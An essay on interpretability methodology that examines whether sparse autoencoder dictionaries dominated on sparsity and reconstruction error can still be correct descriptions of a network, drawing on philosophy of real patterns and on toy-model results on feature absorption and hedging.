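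They also reject the quicker fix of always replacing a longer pattern with a shorter one, because the two may carry different information. The same objection applies to discarding dominated patterns. Suppose researchers have found $s_2$ and a version of $s_1$ with 10 megabytes of junk attached, but haven't yet found $s_1$ on its own. Both patterns leave 400 megabytes to explain, and $s_2$ is shorter, so $s_2$ dominates. If the researchers discarded the dominated pattern, they would lose everything they knew about $s_1$.

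So B's better scores don't show that B contains what D contains. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether D adds anything to B, which is close to what Leask and colleagues did when they moved single latents from one SAE into another. The same question applies to Green's rule. It is redundant if it is Brown's rule with random mistakes added, but not if Green has noticed something about the cases that Brown gets wrong, even though Green's rule is worse on both counts.

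### McAllister's attack

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no test of this kind can work. Treat a dataset $y$ as a list of numbers. Pick any other list $a$ of the same length, and subtract it from $y$ to get a remainder $r_a$. Then

$$y = a + r_a = b + r_b = c + r_c = \dots$$

and so on without end. Every list is a pattern in the data, with some amount of noise.

Scientists often use several of these splits at once. Measurements of sea level fit a squashed sphere, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. Variations in gravity add broad hills and valleys, making the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds produce finer patterns. The squashed sphere is the simplest pattern and leaves the largest errors, while the finer patterns are more complex and fit the measurements more closely. All of these patterns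 have causes, so McAllister's examples so far fit Dennett's view well.

It is hard to say which patterns correspond to nothing in the world. McAllister allows only criteria that don't assume what the world contains and don't depend on the investigator's preferences. Those conditions rule out counting a pattern as real whenever its noise is below 10%, because nothing in the world makes 10% the right threshold. Dennett's requirement that a pattern allow a shorter description of the data than the bit map is less arbitrary, so McAllister needs a separate argument against it.

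That argument is about background noise. How well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on everything else that affected the data. If the background noise changes, a different pattern may compress the data best, even though the cause under study has not changed.

Suppose a device warms a box by one degree one minute and cools it by one degree the next. Draughts and sunlight also affect the temperature. The half-and-half pattern in the table below has no separate cause.

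| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating pattern (the device) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Half-and-half pattern | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| First background | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First readings | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second background | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second readings | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

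In the first experiment, the alternating pattern needs one correction, at minute 4, and the half-and-half pattern needs three, at minutes 2, 5 and 7. In the second, the alternating pattern needs three corrections and the half-and-half pattern needs one. The two rules are about equally short, so the best description switches from the pattern with a cause to the one without. A dominance test on simplicity and error would reject the alternating pattern in the second experiment, even though the device produced it.

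Exactly the same is true of dictionaries, because L0 and reconstruction error are averages over whichever activations the researcher collected. For the same network, B could dominate D on English prose but be dominated by it on computer code.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because the world causes the whole of every measurement and so must also cause every part, including the parts that scientists call noise. For example, astronomers who studied starlight from the ground used to ignore the marks that atmospheric ozone left on their records, but a later researcher used those marks to work out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. In an earlier paper, *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2011), McAllister went further and concluded that the world contains all possible structures.

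### How well the attack works

The positive conclusion is the weaker of the two. A sea level 2 metres above some reference level can also be written as 50 metres plus −48 metres. Something caused the 2 metres, but it doesn't follow that anything contributed 50. The ozone example shows only that noise sometimes has an interesting cause, not that every way of dividing up the data has one.

The negative argument is stronger, but it counts against some views more than others. In a longer series with errors in the same proportions, describing the data with either pattern in the table would take fewer bits than the bit map in both experiments, so Dennett's own test would accept both patterns throughout. Dennett also never promised that each real pattern has its own cause. The argument mainly counts against the view that only the most economical pattern reveals something about the world. McAllister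 thinks Ladyman and Ross hold this view, and reads their definition as allowing at most one real pattern per dataset. But $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both real patterns in the same dataset on their definition, so this reading seems right only for patterns that each encode the whole dataset.

A defender can also ask for more data. If the temperature experiment is repeated many times with unrelated backgrounds that average out to zero, the average readings will approach the alternating pattern, and the half-and-half pattern will disappear. McAllister replies that a pattern which fits new data less well is still there, and that we have only learned that its noise level is higher than we thought. This reply seems to overlook that the half-and-half pattern would keep fitting better only if someone arranged the draughts again for every run, and that otherwise anyone who bet on it would stop making money.

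Suñé and Martínez restrict their own definition in a related way. Anyone can turn a random string into a "real pattern" by building a dataset out of two copies of it, so they require the dataset to come from actual research. They don't say exactly which datasets qualify.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman now puts more weight on independent kinds of evidence. Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. Small groups of cells called gliders seem to travel across the grid, and treating them as objects makes prediction much easier. But gliders appear only in that one kind of data, and Ladyman points out that scientists usually accept an object because it turns up in several. The last sceptics accepted atoms when very different experiments gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. The frontier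 can't provide such evidence, since both of its scores come from one set of activations.

### Millhouse's criterion

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse proposed judging a pattern by the interpretation it needs. An account from the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse worked, gives the example of researchers who wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. A brain scan is already an interpretation of raw measurements, and compression tests don't count the work that went into that interpretation.

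On Millhouse's criterion, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. A program with a large enough codebook could translate the ticking of a clock into a game of chess, but the codebook would have to contain the whole game, so the clock would hardly have that pattern.

This criterion helps with the changing background if investigators can examine the system directly. Someone who opened the box could match the device's two states to the alternating pattern with a one-line rule, regardless of the draughts. McAllister could answer that looking inside the box only produces another dataset, which can also be divided into pattern and noise in endless ways. The criterion can rank two patterns, but it sets no point at which a pattern stops being real. It also doesn't justify using the frontier as a test, because neither L0 nor reconstruction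 error measures how long an interpretation has to be.

### Sorting descriptions for inquirers

The remaining reply is that a definition of "pattern" need not list what exists and only has to say what a pattern is. In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen discusses critics who invent perverse patterns, such as every third car that passes a junction, and then complain that the definition allows them. Andersen compares these critics to a chess player who loses on purpose and blames the rules. Andersen defines a pattern by a way of identifying its instances and a tolerance for error, and treats compressibility as just a useful sign that some pattern is present.

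On this view, scientists eliminate perverse patterns by trying to use them. The patterns in a science have to fit together, so that an ecologist can reason from the number of predators to the number of prey, and they have to connect with the patterns in other sciences. A pattern picked at random does neither. McAllister partly agrees, and lets scientists choose patterns for any reason, provided they don't treat the choice as evidence about which patterns are real.

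In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) largely accepts the view that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well, but asks whether the word "real" then adds anything. A physicist who uses such theories and calls their patterns real does the same science as one who uses them and never mentions reality. Wallace answers that physicists describe the world with mathematics first. Saying which objects exist is a way of putting the mathematics into ordinary language, and physicists can choose whichever wording helps most.

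A sealed box of fluid contains about $10^{24}$ atoms, and describing each one takes six numbers. Fluid dynamics replaces these numbers with a few smooth functions, such as density and temperature at each point. Physicists can derive its equations, at least approximately, from the physics of the atoms, and then use them to predict the fluid's behaviour without referring to atoms. A dictionary's low reconstruction error shows that its latents can rebuild the activations, but it doesn't establish a comparable ability to predict what the network will do next from the latents alone.

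If the frontier only sorts descriptions for inquirers, McAllister's argument does little to undermine it, but the sufficiency and necessity claims become much weaker. Sufficiency then means that A, B and C are each a reasonable choice for someone who cares about sparsity and accuracy and trades one against the other at a particular rate. Necessity means that the same person has no reason to choose D. Neither claim settles which dictionary a researcher with a different purpose should use, or whether D describes the network incorrectly.

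## How do the choice of axes and dictionary size decide which dictionaries are dominated?

Whether a dictionary is dominated depends on the plot's axes and on which other dictionaries are plotted. Anyone who defends the frontier as a test therefore needs a reason for choosing L0 and squared error as the axes, and for comparing a dictionary only with those that someone has already trained.

### Wider dictionaries at the same L0

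The plot leaves out width. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the formula is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on width, so it is error that extra latents never remove. With 32 active latents, the formula gives:

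| Width | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 |
| 32,768 | 0.47 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 |

L0 is 32 in every row, so each dictionary dominates all the narrower ones. Measured errors follow the same pattern. The wider of the two Gemma Scope dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used has both a lower L0 (41.5 against 43.4) and a lower error (1.59 against 1.72).

Feature splitting across dictionary sizes is a large part of why people talk about perspectives. But if the dictionary with three base64 latents is as sparse as the smaller one with a single base64 latent, and reconstructs activations more accurately, only the larger one passes the test.

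The predicted error at 32 active latents keeps falling towards 0.20 as width grows, so a dictionary wider than any in the table would dominate them all. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair, since having more latents makes low error easier to achieve.

### Charging for width

The simplest fix is to make width a third axis, so that $P$ can dominate $Q$ only if $P$ has no more latents than $Q$. This restores all four of the GPT-2 dictionaries that fell off the two-axis frontier. Wider dictionaries can no longer dominate narrower ones, and among these dictionaries no narrower one dominates a wider one, because the narrower ones have higher errors. But the fix is rather too lenient, because it protects every narrow dictionary, however bad, from every wider one. Each further axis would make dominance rarer still.

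Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, offer a less arbitrary way to charge for width. They count the bits needed to send an activation to somebody who already has the dictionary. If each active latent's strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the message for one token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

bits long. With $B = 7$, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 is 1, but naming the latent takes about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) So the extreme dictionary that looks unbeatable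 on L0 loses to an ordinary SAE on message length, although the ordinary SAE's copy is less exact.

For the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, the formula gives 584 bits per token for the narrowest and 1,035 for the widest. Each doubling of width increases the message length and reduces the error, so all eight are on the frontier of message length against error. The 49,152-latent dictionary no longer dominates the 3,072-latent one, because it needs 958 bits per token while the smaller one needs 788.

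Using message length instead of L0 can also reverse which dictionary dominates. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. The widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest messages was in between, with latents for pen strokes that appear in several digits. The whole-digit dictionary dominates the stroke dictionary on L0 and error, but the reverse is true when message length replaces L0.

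The same thing happens with feature splitting. Suppose two features each appear on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are present. But if the features are independent, its message length is 0.95 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for the two-latent version. If both features appear together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.69 bits. Splitting therefore shortens the message only when the two features appear together often enough.

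This is probably the best-motivated choice a defender can make, and it is close to Dennett's own test. The defender must still settle details such as how precisely to send each strength and whether common latents get shorter names. This choice also means giving up L0 as the measure of simplicity, so the dictionaries that qualify as legitimate are not the ones on the published plots.

Even comparing dictionaries at the same L0 may be unfair when their widths differ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs with 25 latents trained on toy data with 50 known features. Their latents matched single features best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 that the SAE could represent. A wider SAE can represent more features, so its L0 should be higher. If the two are compared at the same L0, at least one of them has the wrong L0 for its width.

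### Error in the activation or in the output

Squared error weights every direction in the activation equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. The main alternative is to measure how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs for this purpose. Their end-to-end SAE has no reconstruction term in its loss. Training instead penalises active latents and any change in the model's output probabilities. A second version also penalises changes to the activations in later layers. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, runs with similar L0 came out as follows:

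| SAE | L0 | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Both new SAEs dominate the ordinary one on these two axes, but they almost certainly would not on squared error. In another comparison at the same layer, between runs with similar prediction loss, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions averaged 92% of the length of the original activations, and the end-to-end SAE's averaged 31%. A vector that short has a squared error of at least $(1-0.31)^2$, or 48%, of the original's squared length, even if it points in the right direction. These short reconstructions still work in GPT-2 because the model rescales activations before using them.

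Squared error can reward accuracy that barely affects the model's output. In layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents in the ordinary SAE that point away from the direction in which the activations vary most. The version trained on later layers had 2 latents there and reconstructed that direction poorly. But when the researchers replaced this part of each activation (except the first token's) with the same part from another text, the model's output barely changed. Most of those 593 latents may therefore improve the reconstruction without telling us much about what the network computes.

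Two reconstructions can also be equally far from the original and have different effects. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE reconstructions harm the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size do. The gap disappeared when follow-up studies replaced the random changes with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The gap therefore seems to come less from a special defect in SAEs than from the random noise, most of which probably falls in directions that the network ignores.

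The defender has a good reason to measure reconstruction by the network's output, since a perspective on a network ought to capture what the network does. But an SAE could produce the right output through the wrong computation. Activations in later layers differed much more from the originals with the end-to-end SAE than with the ordinary one, and end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different latents. Penalising changes in later layers largely solves both problems, but it adds another criterion and a weight for it. That weight is an engineering choice more than a fact about GPT-2. Braun and colleagues reasonably set it to 2.5 at two of the layers they studied and 0.05 at the third.

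Output loss can also improve while the dictionary stays nearly the same. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and then added output divergence to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss. A very small adjustment to a finished SAE achieved more than half of that benefit, so much of the gap seems to come from one easily corrected error. An SAE that moves onto the output frontier in this way doesn't necessarily have better latents.

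### What L0 and squared error leave open

There are more than two measures of fidelity. Researchers often fit a linear predictor, or readout, to activations to see whether they contain certain information, such as the language of the text. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same L0 and squared error but preserve different readouts.

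Suppose two SAEs, each with one latent per coordinate, reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first outputs (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the second outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25, but each distorts only readouts that use the coordinate it gets wrong. Which SAE is more faithful therefore depends on which readouts matter.

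Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small. One SAE in each pair used ordinary squared error, and the other added a penalty for distorting readouts, averaged over random targets. The SAEs with the penalty distorted readouts 10.6–11.4% less. They also had 0.06–0.31% lower squared error and an L0 of about 30.7 instead of 31.1, so they technically dominated the ordinary SAEs in all three pairs. Under the necessity claim, these small differences in L0 and error would be enough to dismiss the ordinary SAEs, even though they preserved some readouts better.

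Transcoders also raise the question of what a dictionary should reconstruct. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of the network's components from that component's input, so its latents describe a computation and not just a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares the two on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. All the dictionaries below have 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. The detection score measures how accurately a judge, given a language model's explanation of a latent, can identify the texts that activate it.

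| Dictionary | Increase in prediction loss | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.10% | 70.2% |
| Transcoder | 1.23% | 78.7% |
| Skip transcoder | 0.73% | 80.9% |

The SAE dominates the plain transcoder when the comparison uses only sparsity and prediction loss. When it also includes the detection score, neither dominates the other, because the transcoder's latents are much easier to explain.

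The skip transcoder beats both, but it has an advantage that L0 doesn't count: a linear map from the component's input to its output, which contributes on every token. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of this map to future work. If 32 active latents plus an unexplained matrix count as equally sparse as 32 active latents alone, a designer can improve a dictionary's position by moving computation from the latents into the matrix. A defender could count the matrix toward sparsity, but L0 provides no way to decide how many latents it is worth.

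A defender of the Pareto test can choose a fidelity measure on principle once they have decided what they want to know. They would use squared error to study what a layer's state contains and output loss to study what later layers use. But the test was supposed to identify legitimate dictionaries regardless of what anyone wants to know.

### A better search for active latents

A dictionary is a list of directions, so its L0 and error also depend on how the encoder chooses which ones to use. An SAE's encoder chooses them in one quick calculation, and a slower search can do better with the same dictionary.

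Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 60. They kept each decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation not yet explained, then adjusts the strengths of the chosen latents. It used the same number of latents on each token as the original encoder. The unexplained variance fell by 3–5%.

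Dominance has no minimum margin, so even a small gain can change which dictionary is dominated. Dictionary B has an L0 of 50 and leaves 0.20 of the variance unexplained. Suppose a new dictionary, F, has the same L0 but leaves 0.195 unexplained. F then dominates B. If a better search cuts B's unexplained variance by 4%, to 0.192, B dominates F, even though B's directions haven't changed. The plot therefore ranks encoder–dictionary pairs, and the dominated pair may have the better dictionary.

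A defender could give every dictionary its best possible encoder. The principle is clear, but finding the best small set of latents for an activation is computationally intractable in general, so the ranking would still depend on the search method. Changing the encoder also changes what is being judged, because researchers interpret a latent mostly by looking at the texts that activate it, and a different search method activates it on different texts. If a perspective includes claims such as "this text is in base64", the encoder is part of it, so B with gradient pursuit is not quite the same perspective as B without it.

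### Lower error without new features

A wider dictionary may have lower error because it has found features the narrower one missed, and some of the GPT-2 latents, such as the "make sure" latent, support this explanation. Extra latents can also lower the error by describing the same feature more finely.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study how SAEs scale when some features are manifolds, meaning that their values form a curve or surface instead of lying along one direction. Days of the week, for example, could be arranged in a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the latents tiled it, each covering a short arc. Adding latents shortened the arcs and lowered the loss, and dozens of latents could go to this one feature before the loss levelled off.

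*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) helps explain why a circle uses so many latents. In a very wide dictionary, one of the best possible solutions gives each data point its own direction. Points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the decoder's bias, the fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. An ordinary feature varies only in strength, so its values lie on one ray and can share a latent, but every point on a circle around the bias lies on a different ray.

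In a large SAE, latents that tile a common feature are unavailable for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budget problem. Feature $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$, so the best use of $N$ latents minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is simply present or absent, each needs only one latent, and $N$ latents find the $N$ most common features. Suppose instead that the features are manifolds, that the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n_i$ latents is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so many latents go to tiling common manifolds that the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta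 = 0.1$, ten times as many latents find about 5.4 times as many features. Even in a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. Michaud and colleagues don't know how common the true features are or what shapes they have. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. If real manifolds are like that, the problem may be minor.

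Still, a fall in error alone doesn't show which kind of improvement has occurred. Moving latents between SAEs, as Leask and colleagues did, would help, but their similarity shortcut could misclassify latents here. If three latents are evenly spaced around a circle, a fourth placed midway between two of them has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both. Because this is below the 0.7 threshold, the shortcut would classify the fourth latent as novel even though it belongs to the same feature.

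A defender might instead change the unit of sparsity. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that accurate reconstruction requires splitting a feature when it spans more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active together. The paper proposes grouping latents and penalising the number of active groups, so that a circle can be one group of two latents. Counting groups is sensible if the groups match the network's features, but the frontier was meant to help us decide whether a dictionary's parts match those features.

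### Next year's dictionaries

Even with every axis fixed, whether a dictionary is dominated depends on which other dictionaries have been trained. Karvonen lists TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token) and JumpReLU among the designs that shifted the frontier. A ReLU dictionary that was on the frontier in 2023 could therefore be dominated in 2024.

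Training data, as well as design, affects which dictionaries are dominated. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope's general-purpose dictionaries with SAEs trained on text from a single domain. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0. A fair comparison would need an agreed body of text, but general and specialised dictionaries will each do best on different text.

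Read charitably, the proposal compares each dictionary with every dictionary anyone could train, which avoids this problem. This ideal frontier doesn't move when a new paper comes out, as long as the network, body of text and maximum width are fixed. The maximum width keeps a dictionary with one latent per activation from winning, though a penalty on message length would also prevent this.

But the ideal frontier makes the necessity claim very hard to believe. Training methods keep improving, and a better search alone beats the published Gemma Scope encoders at the same L0, so probably no existing SAE is on the ideal frontier. On a strict reading, none of them would count as a perspective on anything. A defender of the claim could also accept dictionaries that come close, say within 5% of the lowest possible error. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nobody knows the lowest possible error,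 and dominance gives no reason to prefer 5% to 1% or 20%.

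## Can a dominated dictionary be the correct one?

The necessity claim is hard to check on a real network because nobody knows the network's true features. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features, so they can build the correct dictionary by hand and see where it falls on the plot.

### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their model has 50 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space and perpendicular to all the others. The most common feature is present on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and an average input contains about 11 features. The features are correlated, so some pairs tend to appear together and others tend not to.

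A BatchTopK SAE with 50 latents, one for each feature, learned all 50 features exactly when trained at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

They also built an SAE whose latents were the 50 true features, and limited it to the same number of active latents as the trained SAE. At an L0 of 5, this correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one had 2.73. The two also have the same width, so the trained dictionary dominates the correct one. The trained SAEs had lower error whenever L0 was below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents looked almost nothing like the true features.

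In a smaller model with five features, two of them present on average, an SAE started at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved it away. The error therefore doesn't come from training getting stuck in a bad solution. One of the five features was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up some of it. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount. On real text, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature because the two topics rarely appear together.

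### Why mixing lowers the error

Two features are enough to show the mechanism. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. On 40% of inputs only the first feature is present, on 40% only the second, and on 20% both. The SAE has two latents and no bias, and it can use only one latent per input.

The true dictionary has one latent along $f_1$ and one along $f_2$. It reconstructs an input perfectly when only one feature is present. When both are present, it reconstructs only one, which gives a squared error of 1, so its expected error is 0.2.

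Now tilt the first latent by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_2$. Inputs with only the second feature still cost nothing, because the second latent hasn't moved. Inputs with only the first feature now cost $\sin^2\theta$, since the latent no longer points straight at them. Inputs with both cost $1 - \sin 2\theta$, because the tilted latent rebuilds part of each feature. The expected error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.4\,\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

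At $\theta = 0$ this is 0.2. It is lowest at 22.5 degrees, where each term is about 0.059 and the total is about 0.117. Both dictionaries use exactly one latent on every input, so the tilted dictionary dominates the true one.

Tilting by a small angle of $\theta$ radians adds about $0.4\,\theta^2$ to the error on inputs with only the first feature and removes about $0.4\,\theta$ from the error on inputs with both, so a slight tilt always lowers the total error here. *Sparse but Wrong* proves more generally that, for TopK SAEs without a bias, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more features than the SAE may have active latents. Ordinary training will therefore move away from it.

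The true dictionary loses only because of the limit on active latents. If the SAE could use a second latent when both features are present, L0 would rise to 1.2 and the true dictionary would have no error. The tilted one would still have an error of about 0.059, because it cannot reproduce the first feature alone.

### Too few latents

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents overall. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this with one latent and two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. The decoder's bias included 0.2 of the other feature, which matched that feature's frequency.

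The proof in *Sparse but Wrong* requires only that features occur together, but the trained SAEs mixed features only when they were correlated. The SAEs' bias probably explains this mismatch, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing that feature into a latent then improves reconstruction only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

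When the features were correlated, the single latent mixed them. In one test, the second feature appeared on a fifth of the inputs that contained the first, and never without it. The latent ended up with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the second feature didn't make the latent active any more often.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they continued training a copy without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent should drop that feature and shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. On Gemma-2-2b, the effect was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or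 fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried. If this shift does measure hedging, a dictionary of the same width with one pure feature per latent would probably have higher error than the SAEs people train.

### Feature absorption

A correct dictionary can also be dominated when it has enough latents and is free to use as many as it needs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of the word "short". A natural dictionary would have one latent for words that start with S and another for "short", and both would be active on "short". An SAE can get exactly the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent off for that word.

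This is feature absorption, which can happen whenever one feature (the child) appears only when another (the parent) does. Chanin and colleagues tested it with four features and four latents. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other features on 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the child appeared only with the parent, the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions.

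For the parent and child, the correct dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Both can reconstruct perfectly, so the absorbing dictionary dominates. This is a harder case for the necessity claim than the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*, because the correct dictionary is dominated at its own natural L0 and with no reconstruction error.

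The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent that seems to represent "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model for the word's first letter and measured how much higher it scored S than other letters. Removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than removing any other. But when they first took the "starts with S" direction out of that latent, removing the latent had no significant effect. So the "short" latent was carrying the information about the letter S that the model used.

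*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or L0 didn't get rid of it. *Feature Hedging* reports that Matryoshka SAEs, a later design meant to prevent absorption, have more hedging instead.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption follows from the objective, so a better training method with the same objective would not avoid it. Dorrell sets aside the encoder and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty.

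One condition links the angle between two latents to how they are active together. Let $z_e$ be the value of latent $e$ on each token, and $\bar{z}_e$ the same value minus its average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions of latents $d$ and $e$, then at an optimum $-\cos\theta$ has to lie within the range of

$$\frac{\bar{z}_e}{|\min \bar{z}_e|}$$

over the tokens where latent $d$ is off.

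Suppose $d$ stands for "dog" and $e$ for "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is at its minimum of zero whenever the dog latent is off. The ratio is then always −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents that fire on dogs and on labradors is therefore never optimal.

A dictionary can avoid this restriction in two ways. Feature splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, so no latent is the parent of another. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent but turns it off for labradors, so it means "a dog of some other breed". If the dog latent is off at least half the time that the labrador latent is active, the condition allows any angle. An earlier post, Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), made a similar argument, that the L1 penalty can favour common combinations of features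 over the features themselves.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 frequently active latents, no pair violated it on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of these looked like a parent and a child. So the lack of parent–child pairs on text like the training data is weak evidence about whether the network represents "dog" and "labrador" separately, since an SAE close to an optimum would lack them either way.

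The theory covers only an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, whereas the frontier counts active latents (L0) and trained encoders are imperfect. But the parent and child calculations above use L0 directly and support the same conclusion. If a network represents hierarchies, a dictionary that describes them faithfully will tend to be dominated no matter how good training becomes.

### A better curve without better features

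None of this means that dominated dictionaries are usually the better ones. The full results of the toy comparison between TopK and L1 training in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, from July 2026, are mixed. Each of the 22 features that the toy network represents well counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring sign. The figures are averages over three runs:

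| Training | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Each TopK SAE dominates the L1 SAE in the row below it, but it recovers more features only in the first two pairs, even though its advantage in reconstruction is much larger in the last two.

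The number of features present in each input helps explain the pattern. Each of the 32 input features is on 5% of the time, so an average input has 1.6 active features, and every SAE in the table has an L0 well above that. An SAE can use the extra active latents to lower its error in ways unrelated to finding features, which fits what *Sparse but Wrong* found at an L0 of 18.

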